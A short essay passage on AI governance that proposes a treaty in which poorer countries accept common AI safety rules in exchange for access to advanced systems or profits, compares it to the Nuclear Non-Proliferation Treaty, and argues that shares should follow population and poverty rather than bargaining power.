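Poorer countries would do better if they had something to offer in return. Countries could, for example, accept common safety rules for AI in exchange for access to advanced systems or part of the profits. Leading developers would have a reason to share, because a dangerous system built anywhere could threaten them too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and the treaty's members agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology.

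But such a bargain rewards countries for what they could do if they refused it. A government that might build its own advanced AI, or that hosts important data centres, could demand a great deal. Malawi has little to withhold, although its people face the same risk of extinction as everyone else. A fairer treaty would set each country's share by its population and poverty, and the countries with the most bargaining power would have to agree not to use it.
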